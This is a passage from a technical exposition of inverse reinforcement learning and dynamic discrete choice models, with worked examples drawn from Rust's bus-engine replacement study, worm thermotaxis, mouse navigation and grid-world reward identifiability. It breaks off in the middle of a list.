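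The result also depends on the assumption that costs rise linearly. When Rust used a cubic cost function instead, the myopic and forward-looking models fitted almost equally well, with the myopic model very slightly ahead on the pooled data. He notes that the data can't identify the discount factor without some prior knowledge of the reward's shape. The better evidence against myopia is the size of the costs it implies. A myopic Zurcher would have to believe that a newer bus with 300,000 miles on its engine costs about $7,500 a month more to run than one with a new engine. In the forward-looking model, the difference is about $230.

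The data contain few engines with more than 300,000 miles, so cost curves that fit the rest of the data equally well give very different replacement probabilities at high mileage. Rust could also question the agent, and he asked Zurcher which of these replacement patterns described his own behaviour. Zurcher chose those in which the probability levels off at 7 or 8 per cent a month after 350,000 miles, which come from costs that rise in a straight line or with the square root of mileage. Rust rejected the cubic cost curve partly because of these conversations.

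The model assumes that each month's shocks are independent of the last month's, so once the observer knows the mileage, last month's decision should not help to predict this month's. It does help for the newer buses, so the assumption fails for them, but no such effect is detectable for the 1975 buses. Rust suspects the cause is lasting differences between individual buses that the records don't show.

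Ferrall (2023), in *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, found that the original program rounded mileage incorrectly in months with a replacement. Correcting the error changed the mileage probabilities slightly but left the tests for myopia essentially unchanged, so the error does not explain Rust's result. Ferrall kept the straight-line costs, however, so the paper does not resolve the objection about their shape.

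### Engines at other prices

Once Rust had estimated R and w, he could change the price of an engine, solve the decision problem again and predict how many engines Zurcher would buy. He could not predict this directly from past purchases, because the price had hardly varied. He used the weights for the 1975 buses. At the actual price, the model predicts replacement after about 288,000 miles on average, compared with 257,000 in the records. At the rate those buses were driven, that is about one engine per bus every eight years.

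The myopic and forward-looking models agree at the actual engine price because Rust fitted both to the same replacements. If engines were cheaper, the myopic manager would buy more of them than the forward-looking manager, and if they were more expensive, he would buy fewer. A myopic manager who keeps an old engine counts the whole price of a new one as saved. A forward-looking manager knows that he will have to pay it eventually, so a higher price gives him less reason to wait than it gives the myopic manager. Rust could not test either prediction because he had no data on purchases at other prices.

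### Frequencies reveal long-run values

Hotz and Miller (1993), in *Conditional Choice Probabilities and the Estimation of Dynamic Models*, showed that an observer can skip most of this computation. They proved that, given the distribution of the shocks, the probabilities with which an agent chooses its actions in a state determine the differences between the values of those actions. Under softmax choice with a noise scale of 1, those differences are simply the log odds:

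ln[P(a|s)/P(b|s)] = Q(s,a) − Q(s,b).

The frequencies therefore reveal differences in long-run value, not in immediate reward. In Rust's model of the 1975 buses, the chance of replacement at 450,000 miles is about 7 per cent a month, so the log odds are ln(0.07/0.93), or −2.6. The immediate reward for replacing the engine is 9.9 units lower than for keeping it. The other 7.3 units, worth about $5,400, are what Zurcher expects to save later by having a new engine. An observer who took the log odds for the difference in immediate reward would estimate that difference at about a quarter of its true size.

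When an engine has zero mileage, the bus has the same future whether Zurcher keeps it or replaces it with another new one. The two actions differ only by the immediate cost R, so the log odds would give R exactly. But with R at about 10, he would replace a new engine only about once in 24,000 opportunities, and Rust had 8,156 decisions across all mileages. Rust's estimate of R therefore comes from decisions about older engines and from the assumed shape of the costs.

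Hotz and Miller used their result to avoid solving the Bellman equation again for every guess of the weights. Under softmax choice, the value of a state can be written using any one of its actions:

V(s) = Q(s,a) − ln P(a|s).

In their example, a couple decides in each period whether to be sterilised. Sterilisation is irreversible, so its value depends only on the children the couple already has, and the observer can write it down for any given weights. The value of the couple's situation is the value of sterilisation minus the logarithm of the share of couples in that situation who choose it. If few choose it, the alternative must be worth much more. To value waiting one more period, the observer needs only those shares in the next period, which the observer can estimate by counting. Hotz and Miller applied the method to a 1975 survey of married couples, where there were so many possible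 family histories that solving the model repeatedly would have taken too much computation.

Sixty replacements spread over 90 mileage steps leave many steps with none, so counting fails there because the logarithm of zero is undefined, as it did for the bighorn sheep. Rust's method avoids this by using the same two weights for all mileages. Hotz and Miller's shortcut also applies mainly to estimation. They point out that predicting what agents would do under new rules generally still requires solving the new decision problem.

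### A two-step example

A made-up choice shows how the frequency ratio can get even the sign of a reward difference wrong. Action A pays 1 and ends the task. Action B pays 0 and leads to a second state, which pays 2 and ends the task. The noise scale is 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, so

Q(A) = 1

Q(B) = 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8

P(B) = exp(1.8)/[exp(1.8) + exp(1)] = 0.69.

The agent chooses B about 69 per cent of the time. With a uniform baseline, the log of B's frequency ratio exceeds A's by ln(0.69/0.31) = 0.8. This is the difference in Q, which combines an immediate loss of 1 with a later gain of 1.8. A naive observer would mistake it for the difference in immediate reward and conclude that B's reward is 0.8 higher than A's, when it is 1 lower.

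Knowing where B leads is not enough to correct the mistake. In the second state the agent has only one thing to do and always does it, so its behaviour there carries no information about the payoff. The data provide one equation,

r(B) + 0.9 × r(second state) − r(A) = 0.8,

with three unknown rewards.

### The normalising action

To get from values to rewards, the observer assumes a reward for one action in every state. Rawat and Rust also call this normalising action an anchor. The observer usually chooses an action such as doing nothing or leaving, and sets its reward to zero. A problem with 90 states and two actions has 180 rewards to find but only 90 independent choice probabilities. The assumed rewards for the normalising action supply the other 90 numbers.

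The calculation starts with the value of the normalising action, here called n. Putting the formula for V into the definition of Q gives

Q(s,n) = r(s,n) + γ Σ p(s′|s,n)·[Q(s′,n) − ln P(n|s′)].

The observer has assumed r(s,n), estimated the probabilities and fixed γ, so the only unknowns are the values Q(s,n). Each state gives one equation, and together the equations have exactly one solution. Adding the log odds to Q(s,n) gives Q for every other action. Subtracting the discounted value of the next state from each Q leaves the immediate reward.

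In the two-step example, suppose the normalising actions are A in the first state and the only available action in the second. If the observer somehow knows that their rewards are 1 and 2, then Q(B) = 1 + 0.8 = 1.8, and subtracting 0.9 × 2 leaves a reward of 0 for B, which is correct. If the observer sets both rewards to zero, as is common, Q(B) is 0.8, the second state has a value of zero, and the reward for B is 0.8. This matches the naive estimate, because reading rewards straight from the log odds amounts to assuming that nothing of value comes later.

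Rust's model makes an assumption that has the same effect. It assumes that a replacement costs the same whatever the old engine's mileage, so the only unknown in the reward for replacing is a single number, R, which is the same in every state.

### When the assumed reward is false

Rawat and Rust call the assumption "far from innocuous", because rewards computed from a false value reproduce the observed choices perfectly. In the example, the true rewards (1 for A, 0 for B, 2 for the second state) and the false ones (0, 0.8, 0) both predict that the agent chooses B 69 per cent of the time. The two sets differ only by potential shaping, which adds the discounted potential of the next state to each reward and subtracts the potential of the present state.

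The error appears when the environment changes. Suppose that B now leads to the second state only half the time, and otherwise ends the task with no further reward. The true value of B falls to 0.9 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.9, just below the value of A, so the agent chooses B 48 per cent of the time. The false rewards assign all of B's value to the action itself, so the prediction based on them is still 69 per cent.

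An observer can predict the effects of some other changes correctly with either set of rewards. If 0.5 is added to the reward for A, its advantage rises by 0.5 under both sets, so the observer correctly predicts that the agent will choose B 57 per cent of the time. Rawat and Rust cite work by Kalouptsidi and colleagues (2021) showing that important classes of predictions about the effects of changes hold whichever normalisation the observer picks. Predictions about a different system of transitions generally depend on the normalisation.

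Sometimes the situation suggests a plausible value for the normalising action's reward. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study by Lee and colleagues of readers of serial fiction, who decide after each episode whether to continue. The study treats leaving as the normalising action, with a reward of zero and no rewards afterwards. It then predicts how readers would respond if the publisher charged for different episodes, and recommends keeping the weaker episodes free and charging for the gripping ones. Setting the reward for leaving to zero is less safe if readers who leave have better things to do at some times than at others, because an attractive alternative would then appear in the estimates as a fault in the story.

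### Faster estimation

Much recent work aims to reduce the computation. Each Newton step in Rust's method takes time proportional to the cube of the number of states, so doubling the states multiplies the work by eight. In *Deep Inverse Q-learning with Constraints*, Kalweit, Werling and colleagues (2020) compute rewards directly from the logarithms of action probabilities and solve the decision problem once instead of once per guess at the rewards. On a standard test problem, this was up to several orders of magnitude faster than maximum-entropy methods, which derive the same softmax policy in a different way.

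Kalweit and colleagues also claim to recover the agent's true reward, but their equations cannot determine it. If the same number is added to the reward of every action in a state, the equations for that state still hold. They prove that a solution always exists, but there are infinitely many, and the one the program returns depends on how it solves the equations.

Rawat and Rust survey several newer methods. Oğuz and Bray (2026) rewrite the Bellman equation to remove the inner loop from the search, and report estimation up to a thousand times faster, even when a neural network represents the reward. Adusumilli and Eckardt (2025) start from Hotz and Miller's method but learn the long-run values from recorded transitions, so the observer doesn't need a model of how the state changes. When a simple model of the transitions would have been correct, their estimates are less precise than ones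 that use it. Kang and colleagues (2025) also use recorded transitions, training one neural network for Q and another for the expected value of the next state. Their method still needs a normalising action, because faster computation adds no information about the rewards.

### Averages instead of a single action

In many problems no action has an obviously known reward. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) allows the observer to fix an average reward instead. The observer picks a reference policy, such as choosing every action equally often, and assumes a value for the average reward that policy would earn in each state. Using a normalising action is the special case in which the reference policy always takes that action.

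An assumption about the average reward can be just as wrong as one about a single reward. If the observer in the two-step example assumes that choosing at random gives an average reward of zero in both states, the inferred rewards are −0.4 for A, 0.4 for B and 0 for the second state. B's reward again appears to be 0.8 higher than A's. The true averages are 0.5 in the first state and 2 in the second.

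Comparing policies in the environment where the observer watched the agent requires no normalisation. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that using the logarithm of the agent's choice probabilities as the reward gives the correct difference in value between any two policies there. In the example, the log probabilities are −1.17 for A, −0.37 for B and 0 for the only action in the second state. Always choosing B therefore beats always choosing A by 0.8, which is also the difference under the true rewards. Van der Laan and colleagues also show how to put confidence intervals around such comparisons when a flexible machine learning model has estimated the choice probabilities. But the result holds only while the transitions stay the same. If B leads to the second state only half the time, always choosing B is worth 0.1 less than always choosing A under the true rewards, but using the log probabilities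 as the reward still gives a difference of 0.8 in B's favour.

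## Worms seeking a temperature: a baseline for sequences of moves

The frequency ratio can also handle choices with later consequences, provided the observer knows how the agent would move without a goal. Yamaguchi, Naoki and colleagues (2018), in *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning*, used this approach to infer what the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* values. On a surface that is warmer at one end, worms that have lived at 20°C with plenty of food crawl towards 20°C, while worms that have lived at 20°C without food avoid that temperature.

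The researchers placed 80 to 150 worms at a time in the middle of an agar plate 14 centimetres long and let them crawl for an hour. The temperature rose by about 0.45°C per centimetre, from 14 to 20°C on some plates, 17 to 23°C on others and 20 to 26°C on the rest. A camera took about 13 pictures a second, and tracking software turned them into a path for each worm. The researchers described a worm's state by the temperature T and its rate of change dT, and left out position on the plate because a worm has no way of knowing where it is.

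### Paying to depart from passive movement

Harold Zurcher could either keep an engine or replace it, but a crawling worm has no such list of actions. Todorov (2009), in *Efficient computation of optimal actions*, lets the agent choose its transition probabilities directly. The starting point is the passive dynamics p(s′|s), the probabilities with which the agent would move from state s to each next state s′ if it exerted no control. The agent can replace them with any other probabilities π(s′|s), except that it cannot make an impossible move possible. In each step it pays a control cost equal to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

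control cost = Σ π(s′|s) ln[π(s′|s)/p(s′|s)], with the sum running over the next states s′.

Todorov illustrates this with a fair coin that costs the agent 1 when it lands heads and nothing when it lands tails. If the agent leaves the coin alone, the average cost is 0.5. Forcing tails every time has a control cost of ln 2, about 0.69. The total cost is lowest, at 0.38, when the agent biases the coin to land heads 27 per cent of the time.

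When choices have later consequences, the agent maximises its total reward minus its total control cost. Todorov shows that the best transition probabilities are

π(s′|s) = p(s′|s) exp(v(s′)) / G(s), where G(s) is the sum of p(s′|s) exp(v(s′)) over the next states s′.

Here v is the state value, net of future control costs. The formula resembles a step selection function, but the exponent contains the value of the next state instead of its reward. As with a single choice, the log ratios give the exponents, here the values of the next states, up to a constant:

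ln[π(s′|s)/p(s′|s)] = v(s′) − ln G(s).

The reward then follows from the Bellman equation, which in this model is

r(s) = v(s) − ln G(s).

Todorov's name for exp(v) is desirability. The Bellman equation is linear in desirability, so researchers call this a linearly solvable decision problem.

Dvijotham and Todorov (2010), in *Inverse Optimal Control with Linearly-Solvable MDPs*, used these formulas to infer rewards. They search for the values that make the observed moves most likely, then compute the rewards from those values in a single step. This method never has to solve a planning problem, whereas Rust had to solve one for every guess at the weights. The likelihood also has no local peaks where the search could get stuck.

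Dvijotham and Todorov claim that the behaviour determines the values and rewards uniquely. This is possible because the model fixes the penalty for every departure from passive movement and makes the remaining reward depend only on the present state. This rules out potential shaping, which would add a term that depends on the next state. The uniqueness therefore comes from an assumption, as it does with a normalising action, and it requires the observer to know the passive dynamics.

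### Three zones

Suppose a worm moves between three zones in a row: far, near and home. The passive and observed probabilities are made up.

| Move | Passive | Observed | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far to far | 50% | 33.3% | −0.41 |
| Far to near | 50% | 66.7% | 0.29 |
| Near to far | 25% | 8.3% | −1.10 |
| Near to near | 50% | 33.3% | −0.41 |
| Near to home | 25% | 58.3% | 0.85 |
| Home to near | 50% | 22.2% | −0.81 |
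| Home to home | 50% | 77.8% | 0.44 |

With the value of the far zone set to 0, the moves out of the near zone give values of 0.69 for near and 1.95 for home. The other moves are consistent with these values. Moves out of the far zone also make near worth 0.69 more than far, and moves out of the home zone make home worth 1.25 more than near. If the moves had been inconsistent, no single set of values could have explained the behaviour under this passive model.

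The desirabilities are 1 for the far zone, 2 for the near zone and 7 for home. For the near zone, G is 0.25 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.25 × 7 = 3, so its reward is ln(2/3), or −0.41. The same calculation gives −0.41 for the far zone and 0.44 for home. The near and far zones have the same reward, and the near zone has a higher value only because it is next to home.

These rewards equal the log frequency ratios for staying put. This is true in general here, because when s′ is s, the log ratio is v(s) − ln G(s), which is the formula for the reward. If the task never ends, the formula assumes that the agent's average net reward is zero. Without that assumption, the observer could add the same number to all three rewards.

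Measuring how much time the worm spends in each zone would give a different answer. In the long run, it spends 3 per cent of its time in the far zone, 27 per cent in the near zone and 70 per cent at home, compared with 25, 50 and 25 per cent if it moved passively. The ratios of actual to passive time are 0.13, 0.53 and 2.8, so the near zone appears four times as attractive as the far zone, although the two have the same reward.

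### The value maps

For real worms, Yamaguchi and colleagues assumed that an undirected worm keeps crawling in roughly the same direction. In their passive model, dT stays constant apart from random noise, and T changes at the rate dT, also with noise. They divided combinations of T and dT into a grid and estimated a value for each cell, penalising large differences between neighbouring cells. On artificial data with known values, this smoothing cut the error by 88 per cent.

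For fed worms, desirability was highest at 20°C when the temperature was steady. Below 20°C the worms favoured states in which the temperature was rising, and above 20°C they favoured states in which it was falling. The researchers call this pattern directed migration. The map also had a ridge where the change in temperature (dT) was near zero, at 20°C and other temperatures, meaning that worms tended to crawl along lines of constant temperature.

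The map for starved worms had a dip at 20°C. The starved worms also followed lines of constant temperature, but they did not show the pattern of directed migration. Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that starved worms escape from 20°C using only the temperature itself, while fed worms also use its rate of change.

They then repeated the analysis on worms in which they had genetically destroyed one type of sensory neuron. Worms without AWC neurons behaved normally and had a normal map. Worms without AFD neurons, which respond to changes in temperature, headed for the cold. Their desirability map rose steadily as the temperature fell and no longer depended on dT. This is the strongest evidence that the maps reflect something real about the worms, because earlier experiments that did not use inverse reinforcement learning had established what AFD neurons sense.

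The statistical checks are less demanding. A model with both T and dT predicted held-out movements of fed worms better than one with T alone (p = 0.0002), which supports the claim that fed worms use the rate of change. Simulated worms following the inferred values gathered around 20°C, but so had the real worms that supplied the data. The researchers also applied the method to 1,000 shuffled temperature records and found that both patterns were stronger in the real data than chance would explain (p < 0.001). This rules out aimless wandering but not other explanations of directed movement.

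The maps also leave out part of the behaviour. Worms alternate between long runs and brief, sharp turns, and most of the data come from the runs. The researchers found no relationship between desirability and the rate of sharp turns, so the values explain how worms steer during runs but not how often they turn sharply.

### Errors in the passive model

If the passive probabilities leave out a factor that affects how the worm moves, the observer will mistake its effect for part of what the worm values. Suppose that, for some mechanical reason, the passive worm in the three-zone example is twice as likely to enter or stay in the home zone, relative to its other moves, as the observer assumes. The correct passive probabilities from the near zone are then 20, 40 and 40 per cent, and a worm at home stays there 67 per cent of the time without trying. The same observed moves now give rewards of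 −0.41 for far, −0.18 for near and 0.15 for home. The observer had therefore inferred a reward for home almost three times the correct one, and too low a reward for near. Each set of rewards, combined with its own passive probabilities, reproduces the observed moves perfectly. If the observed probabilities were the passive ones, every reward would be zero.

Dvijotham and Todorov point out that, once the passive dynamics are fixed, the likelihood depends only on how often the agent leaves each state and how often it arrives there, not on which arrival followed which departure. In an unbroken recording, almost every arrival is also the next departure, so the two counts are nearly the same. Apart from the smoothing, the value map is therefore a transformation of the time spent in each state. The passive model matters even more because it determines that transformation. In the three-zone example,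 the shares of time and the passive probabilities are enough to recover the values without observing any moves. The worms' states include dT, so the time spent in each state still contains information about the direction of travel.

Yamaguchi and colleagues set the noise in their passive model to the amount that best predicted the same worms' movements on the gradient. Their model uses the same noise at every temperature, so if worms wander more at some temperatures for purely physical reasons, the difference appears in the map as a preference. Recording worms on a plate at a uniform temperature would have given a separate estimate of how they move without a gradient.

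The noise also determines the cost of control. Todorov lists this as a limitation of the framework, along with the requirement that noise be able to cause every movement that control can. With normally distributed noise, the cost of shifting the average movement by a given amount is inversely proportional to the square of the noise width, so an observer who assumes half the true width overestimates the cost by a factor of four. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Collective Animal Movement* (2020), which applies the framework to animals moving in groups, also interprets control as a cost the agent accepts.

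### A goal or a reflex?

A worm could produce these maps without pursuing a goal. If it has a built-in rule to keep going when the temperature is approaching 20°C and to veer when it isn't, its movements will differ from passive ones in a way that makes 20°C look valuable. Yamaguchi and colleagues themselves compare fed worms to a proportional-derivative controller, which corrects an error according to its size and how fast it is changing, without planning. *Persistent thermal input controls steering behavior in Caenorhabditis elegans* (Ikeda, Matsumoto and Izquierdo, 2021) also treats the worm's steering as a response to thermal input.

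The difference between fed and starved worms doesn't settle whether they are maximising a reward, because feeding could change the setting of a reflex. *Implications of hierarchical Markov models of behavior* points out that a table of transition probabilities describes what an animal does without explaining why. The idea that the animal maximises a reward is an additional assumption.

An experimenter could test that assumption by changing which states the animal can reach. Suppose a barrier blocks the way from near to home in the three-zone example, and the worm has had time to learn this. A worm that pursues reward should stop heading from far to near, because the two zones are equally rewarding and near no longer leads to home. A worm with a fixed rule would still make that move two-thirds of the time. Yamaguchi and colleagues predicted held-out movements under conditions they had already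 recorded, which would work for either kind of worm.

The observer needs the rewards to make the prediction about the barrier. A map of values is not enough, because the values depend on the route home. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) describes a four-legged robot that could plan its steps on different terrain using a reward that researchers had inferred from expert demonstrations.

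### Rewards that switch

The worm study assumes that the reward function stays fixed for the whole hour. Suppose instead that an animal in the three zones heads for home half the time and, with its preferences reversed, for the far zone the other half. Overall, when it is in the near zone, it goes home a third of the time, stays a third of the time and moves to the far zone a third of the time. The passive probabilities for these moves are 25, 50 and 25 per cent, so the animal seems to like home and the far zone equally and dislike the near zone, which is wrong for both phases.

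Ten thirsty mice explored a dark labyrinth with 127 nodes for seven hours. Water was available at one end point, but at most once every 90 seconds, so the value of going there depended on when the mouse had last drunk. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) explains their movements with three reward functions, which the researchers interpret as seeking water, going home and exploring. The model's log-likelihood on held-out data was −0.65, compared with −0.73 for an earlier switching method. If these are averages per move, the two models gave the mouse's actual move a typical probability of about 52 and 48 per cent respectively. The researchers chose three reward functions partly because they already knew of two events in the task and partly because adding more barely improved the predictions.

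Other methods let the reward change gradually. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) compares its switching model with one of these, by Ashwood and colleagues, on 200 paths of thirsty mice and 207 of mice with free access to water. Jha, Shi and colleagues allow both switching and gradual change in *Inferring the evolving objectives that organize animal behavior* (2026). They found that mice hunting crickets switched between a few objectives during a trial, while the rewards of mice learning a labyrinth changed gradually. Their models predicted held-out actions and generated long stretches of behaviour with key features of the mice's actual behaviour.

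A reward that can change is harder to identify, because the observer can explain an unexpected move by a new reward instead of rejecting the old one. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) deals with this by choosing the explanation with the fewest changes of reward. That works if the animal's reward changes abruptly and rarely, but it would split a gradual change into artificial steps. Computation is another obstacle. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) models both freely moving mice and mice in a maze, but recovers rewards only where the states are discrete, because it cannot compute state values otherwise.

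Yamaguchi and colleagues suggested comparing inferred rewards with brain recordings, which would provide evidence independent of the animal's movements. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this for mice that explored an arena without any explicit reward. The researchers inferred rewards from sequences of actions such as grooming and sniffing, then compared them with dopamine levels in the dorsolateral striatum, a brain region where dopamine carries reward-related signals. The correlation was about 0.3, so the inferred rewards account for roughly 9 per cent of the variation in dopamine.

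## A grid world in which many rewards explain one policy

In a simulation, researchers write the reward themselves, so they can check an inferred reward against the true one, which they can't do for a worm or a mouse. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell used a grid of 25 squares. The agent starts in the lower-left corner and heads for the upper-right corner, which holds the only reward and where the agent stays once it arrives. It can move in the four compass directions, but 30 per cent of the time it moves in a random direction instead. The observer knows the transition probabilities, the discount factor and the agent's whole policy, so there is no sampling error, but the policy still doesn't determine the reward.

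### Optimality as a list of inequalities

Ng and Russell let the reward R(s) depend only on the state. Suppose the agent always takes the same action in a given state, and call that action a₁, whether it means "up" in one square or "right" in another. The state values then satisfy

V(s) = R(s) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a₁) V(s′).

Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives the condition for this policy to be optimal. In every state, a₁ must lead to next states that are worth at least as much, on average, as those any other action leads to. The reward R(s) drops out of the comparison because the agent receives it whatever it does next:

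Σ p(s′|s,a₁) V(s′) ≥ Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′) for every state s and every other action a.

The values still depend on the unknown rewards. Stack the rewards into a vector R, and write P₁ and Pₐ for the tables of transition probabilities under a₁ and a. The first equation then gives V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix, and the condition becomes

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action a.

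The observer knows everything here except R. The grid has 25 squares with three alternative actions each, which makes 75 linear inequalities in 25 unknown rewards. If two reward functions satisfy them, so do their sum and any positive multiple of either. A reward of zero everywhere also satisfies them, because both sides are then zero.

### Approaching or escaping

A corridor of three squares is small enough to solve by hand. The agent can move left or right without any noise, the discount factor is 0.9, and moving left from square 1 leaves the agent where it is. Once in square 3, it stays there and collects that square's reward at every step. The observer sees an agent that always moves right, so the state values are

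V(3) = 10R₃

V(2) = R₂ + 9R₃

V(1) = R₁ + 0.9R₂ + 8.1R₃.

In square 1, moving right must be at least as good as staying, so V(2) − V(1) can't be negative. In square 2, the same goes for V(3) − V(1). These differences are the margins by which moving right beats the alternative:

margin in square 1 = −R₁ + 0.1R₂ + 0.9R₃

margin in square 2 = −R₁ − 0.9R₂ + 1.9R₃.

All the reward functions in this table explain the agent's behaviour.

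| Rewards in squares 1, 2, 3 | Margin in square 1 | Margin in square 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| −1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −1, −1, 1 | 1.8 | 3.8 |

With rewards of 0, 0 and 1, the agent is heading for something good in square 3. With −1, 0 and 0, it is getting away from something bad in square 1 and doesn't care which other square it ends up in. It behaves the same way in both cases, but if the experimenter let it stop in square 2, it would walk on under the first reward and have no reason to under the second.

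### A preference for large margins and few rewards

To choose among the rewards that fit, Ng and Russell look for one that separates the observed policy from the alternatives as clearly as possible. For each state they take the margin over the best alternative action, and they add up these margins. Doubling every reward doubles every margin, so the total could grow without limit unless the rewards have a maximum size. A further term penalises the total size of the rewards, which favours explanations with rewards in few states:

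maximise (sum of the margins) − λ (sum of |R(s)| over all states),

subject to the inequalities above and |R(s)| ≤ R_max.

This is a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves quickly even with thousands of unknowns.

In the corridor, the sum of the margins is −2R₁ − 0.8R₂ + 2.8R₃. If each reward can have a maximum size of 1 and there is no penalty, the sum is largest when the rewards are −1, −1 and 1. When λ passes 0.8, the penalty on the reward in square 2 exceeds the margin it adds, and the answer changes to −1, 0 and 1. When λ passes 2, only the reward of 1 in square 3 is left, and above 2.8 the program returns zero everywhere.

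The grid suits this method well because its true reward is zero in 24 of the 25 squares. Shaz-5 re-implemented the experiment in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments*, and the program's estimate was close to the true reward. This is a weak test, because the program already favours rewards that are zero in most squares. With a penalty between 2 and 2.8, we would still conclude that the agent in the corridor wanted to reach square 3, even if it were really escaping from square 1.

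The preference for large margins can even favor incorrect rewards. On the diagonal of the grid from the start to the goal, moving up and moving right are equally good by symmetry, so the true margin is zero, but the observed policy picks one of the two. The program can increase its score by assigning rewards that make the chosen direction better, and only the penalty counteracts this.

Ng and Russell also tested their method on the "mountain car", a standard problem in which a car too weak to drive straight up a hill must build up speed by rolling back and forth. Position and speed vary continuously, so there are infinitely many states and the observer can't write down every inequality. Ng and Russell made the reward a weighted sum of features and checked the inequalities at a sample of states.

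Unlike most later methods, the linear program can't get stuck at a solution that is only better than nearby ones. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, return to this formulation because avoiding this problem matters when robustness and reproducibility are critical. They rewrite it so that CVXPY, a general-purpose optimisation package, can solve it. Reproducible estimates can still be wrong, since two laboratories using the same penalty on the corridor would both place the goal in square 3 whether or not it was there.

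### Keeping a distribution over rewards

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, objected that a typical problem contains too little information to give a single answer. In their example, the agent's preferred action in one state leads back to that state 40 per cent of the time and to each of two others 30 per cent of the time. A high reward in any of the three states would explain why the agent keeps taking this action. Instead of choosing one, the observer can give each candidate reward a probability and update it as the evidence comes in:

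probability of R given the behaviour ∝ prior probability of R × probability of the behaviour given R.

For the last factor, Ramachandran and Amir use a softmax rule. The agent takes action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(αQ*(s,a)), where Q* is the action value if the agent acts optimally from then on. α is one over the noise scale and reflects how reliable the observer thinks the agent is. In Rust's model of the bus manager, by contrast, the action values include the effect of noise in later choices.

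Suppose the observer of the corridor sets α to 1 and gives equal prior probability to three rewards: the goal in square 3 (0, 0, 1), the escape from square 1 (−1, 0, 0) and zero everywhere. The agent moves right from square 1 and again from square 2. The probability of this trip is 59 per cent under the goal reward, 51 per cent under the escape reward and 25 per cent under zero reward. After one trip, the three rewards have probabilities of about 44, 38 and 19 per cent. After ten such trips, the goal reward has a probability of 81 per cent, the escape reward 19 per cent, and zero reward close to zero.

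The goal reward fits better only because of the reward sizes the observer assumed. If the escape reward were −2 instead of −1, the probability of an error-free trip would be 74 per cent, higher than under the goal reward. The pattern of the agent's mistakes would be better evidence. Under the goal reward, the agent turns the wrong way 31 per cent of the time in square 1 but only 15 per cent in square 2. Under an escape reward of any size, mistakes are equally common in both squares. An agent that never makes mistakes shows no such pattern, so the observer could never learn from watching it whether it was approaching or escaping.

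The prior is what the observer believes about the rewards before seeing the agent act. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior for an observer with no opinion, and a Laplacian prior, which is sharply peaked at zero, when most states probably have negligible rewards. In simulated adventure games, where players hunt for treasure and avoid traps, they used a prior that links the rewards of neighbouring states. For instance, whether a door is locked no longer matters once the player has the treasure. The rewards inferred with this prior were more accurate than those inferred with priors that treated every state separately.

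They also state, but omit the proof, that Ng and Russell's program is equivalent to picking the most probable reward under a Laplacian prior, provided that the agent's policy is optimal and the observer knows all of it. The penalty on the size of the rewards corresponds to such a prior. But the sum of the margins doesn't exactly match a softmax likelihood, because the probability of the observed action levels off near 1 once that action is clearly the best, while the sum keeps rising with the margin.

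An observer who needs a single estimate can take the average of the distribution, which minimises the expected squared error. The observer can also use this average to decide how to act on the agent's behalf. A fixed policy's total expected reward is a weighted sum of the rewards in the states, so the policy's average value over all the candidate rewards equals its value under the average reward. Ramachandran and Amir use this to prove that the best policy for the average reward minimises the expected loss. But the average may not resemble any of the likely explanations. An observer who thinks the goal and escape rewards are equally likely would get average rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5.

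Computing the average exactly is too hard in most problems, so Ramachandran and Amir sample rewards with a random walk called PolicyWalk. At each step, the program changes the current reward slightly and checks whether the same policy is still best. If it isn't, the program can usually repair it in a few rounds of computation, which is much faster than solving the problem from scratch. The program accepts the change with a probability that depends on how plausible the new reward is compared with the old one, so in the long run it visits each reward in proportion to its probability.

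Ramachandran and Amir tested this on random problems with 10 to 1,000 states. Their estimates were closer to the true rewards than those of Ng and Russell's program, and the resulting policies lost less reward. But the test conditions favoured the Bayesian method. Ng and Russell's program assumes perfect behaviour, whereas one simulated agent had stopped learning before it reached the optimal policy and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead. The program is also biased towards rewards concentrated in a few states, and the true rewards were spread more widely because they came from a normal distribution.

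Keeping a distribution over rewards makes the ambiguity visible but doesn't remove it. If two rewards give every possible observation the same probability, their relative probability stays the same as in the prior, however many observations there are. The observer therefore needs to know which rewards the observations can't distinguish.

### Rewards that leave the best actions unchanged

An observer can't infer the size of the rewards from an exactly optimal policy. Multiplying all the rewards by 10 multiplies every policy's value by 10, so the best policy stays the best. If the task never ends, adding the same number c to every reward also leaves the best policy unchanged, because it raises every policy's value by c/(1 − γ). In the corridor, the rewards −1, 0, 0 and 0, 1, 1 differ by a constant of 1, so they have the same margins.

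In tasks that end, though, adding a constant to every reward can change the policy. In the two-step example, action A gives a reward of 1 and ends the task, while action B gives 0 and leads to a second state that gives 2. Adding 1 to every reward increases B's advantage, because the agent collects the extra 1 twice on that route. The value of A rises to 2 and that of B to 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7, so a softmax agent chooses B 85 per cent of the time instead of 69.

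The rewards can also change in ways that have nothing to do with constants or scaling. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, describe the whole set of rewards with the same best actions. An observer can construct any member of it as follows:

1. Choose any number Ψ(s) as the value of each state.
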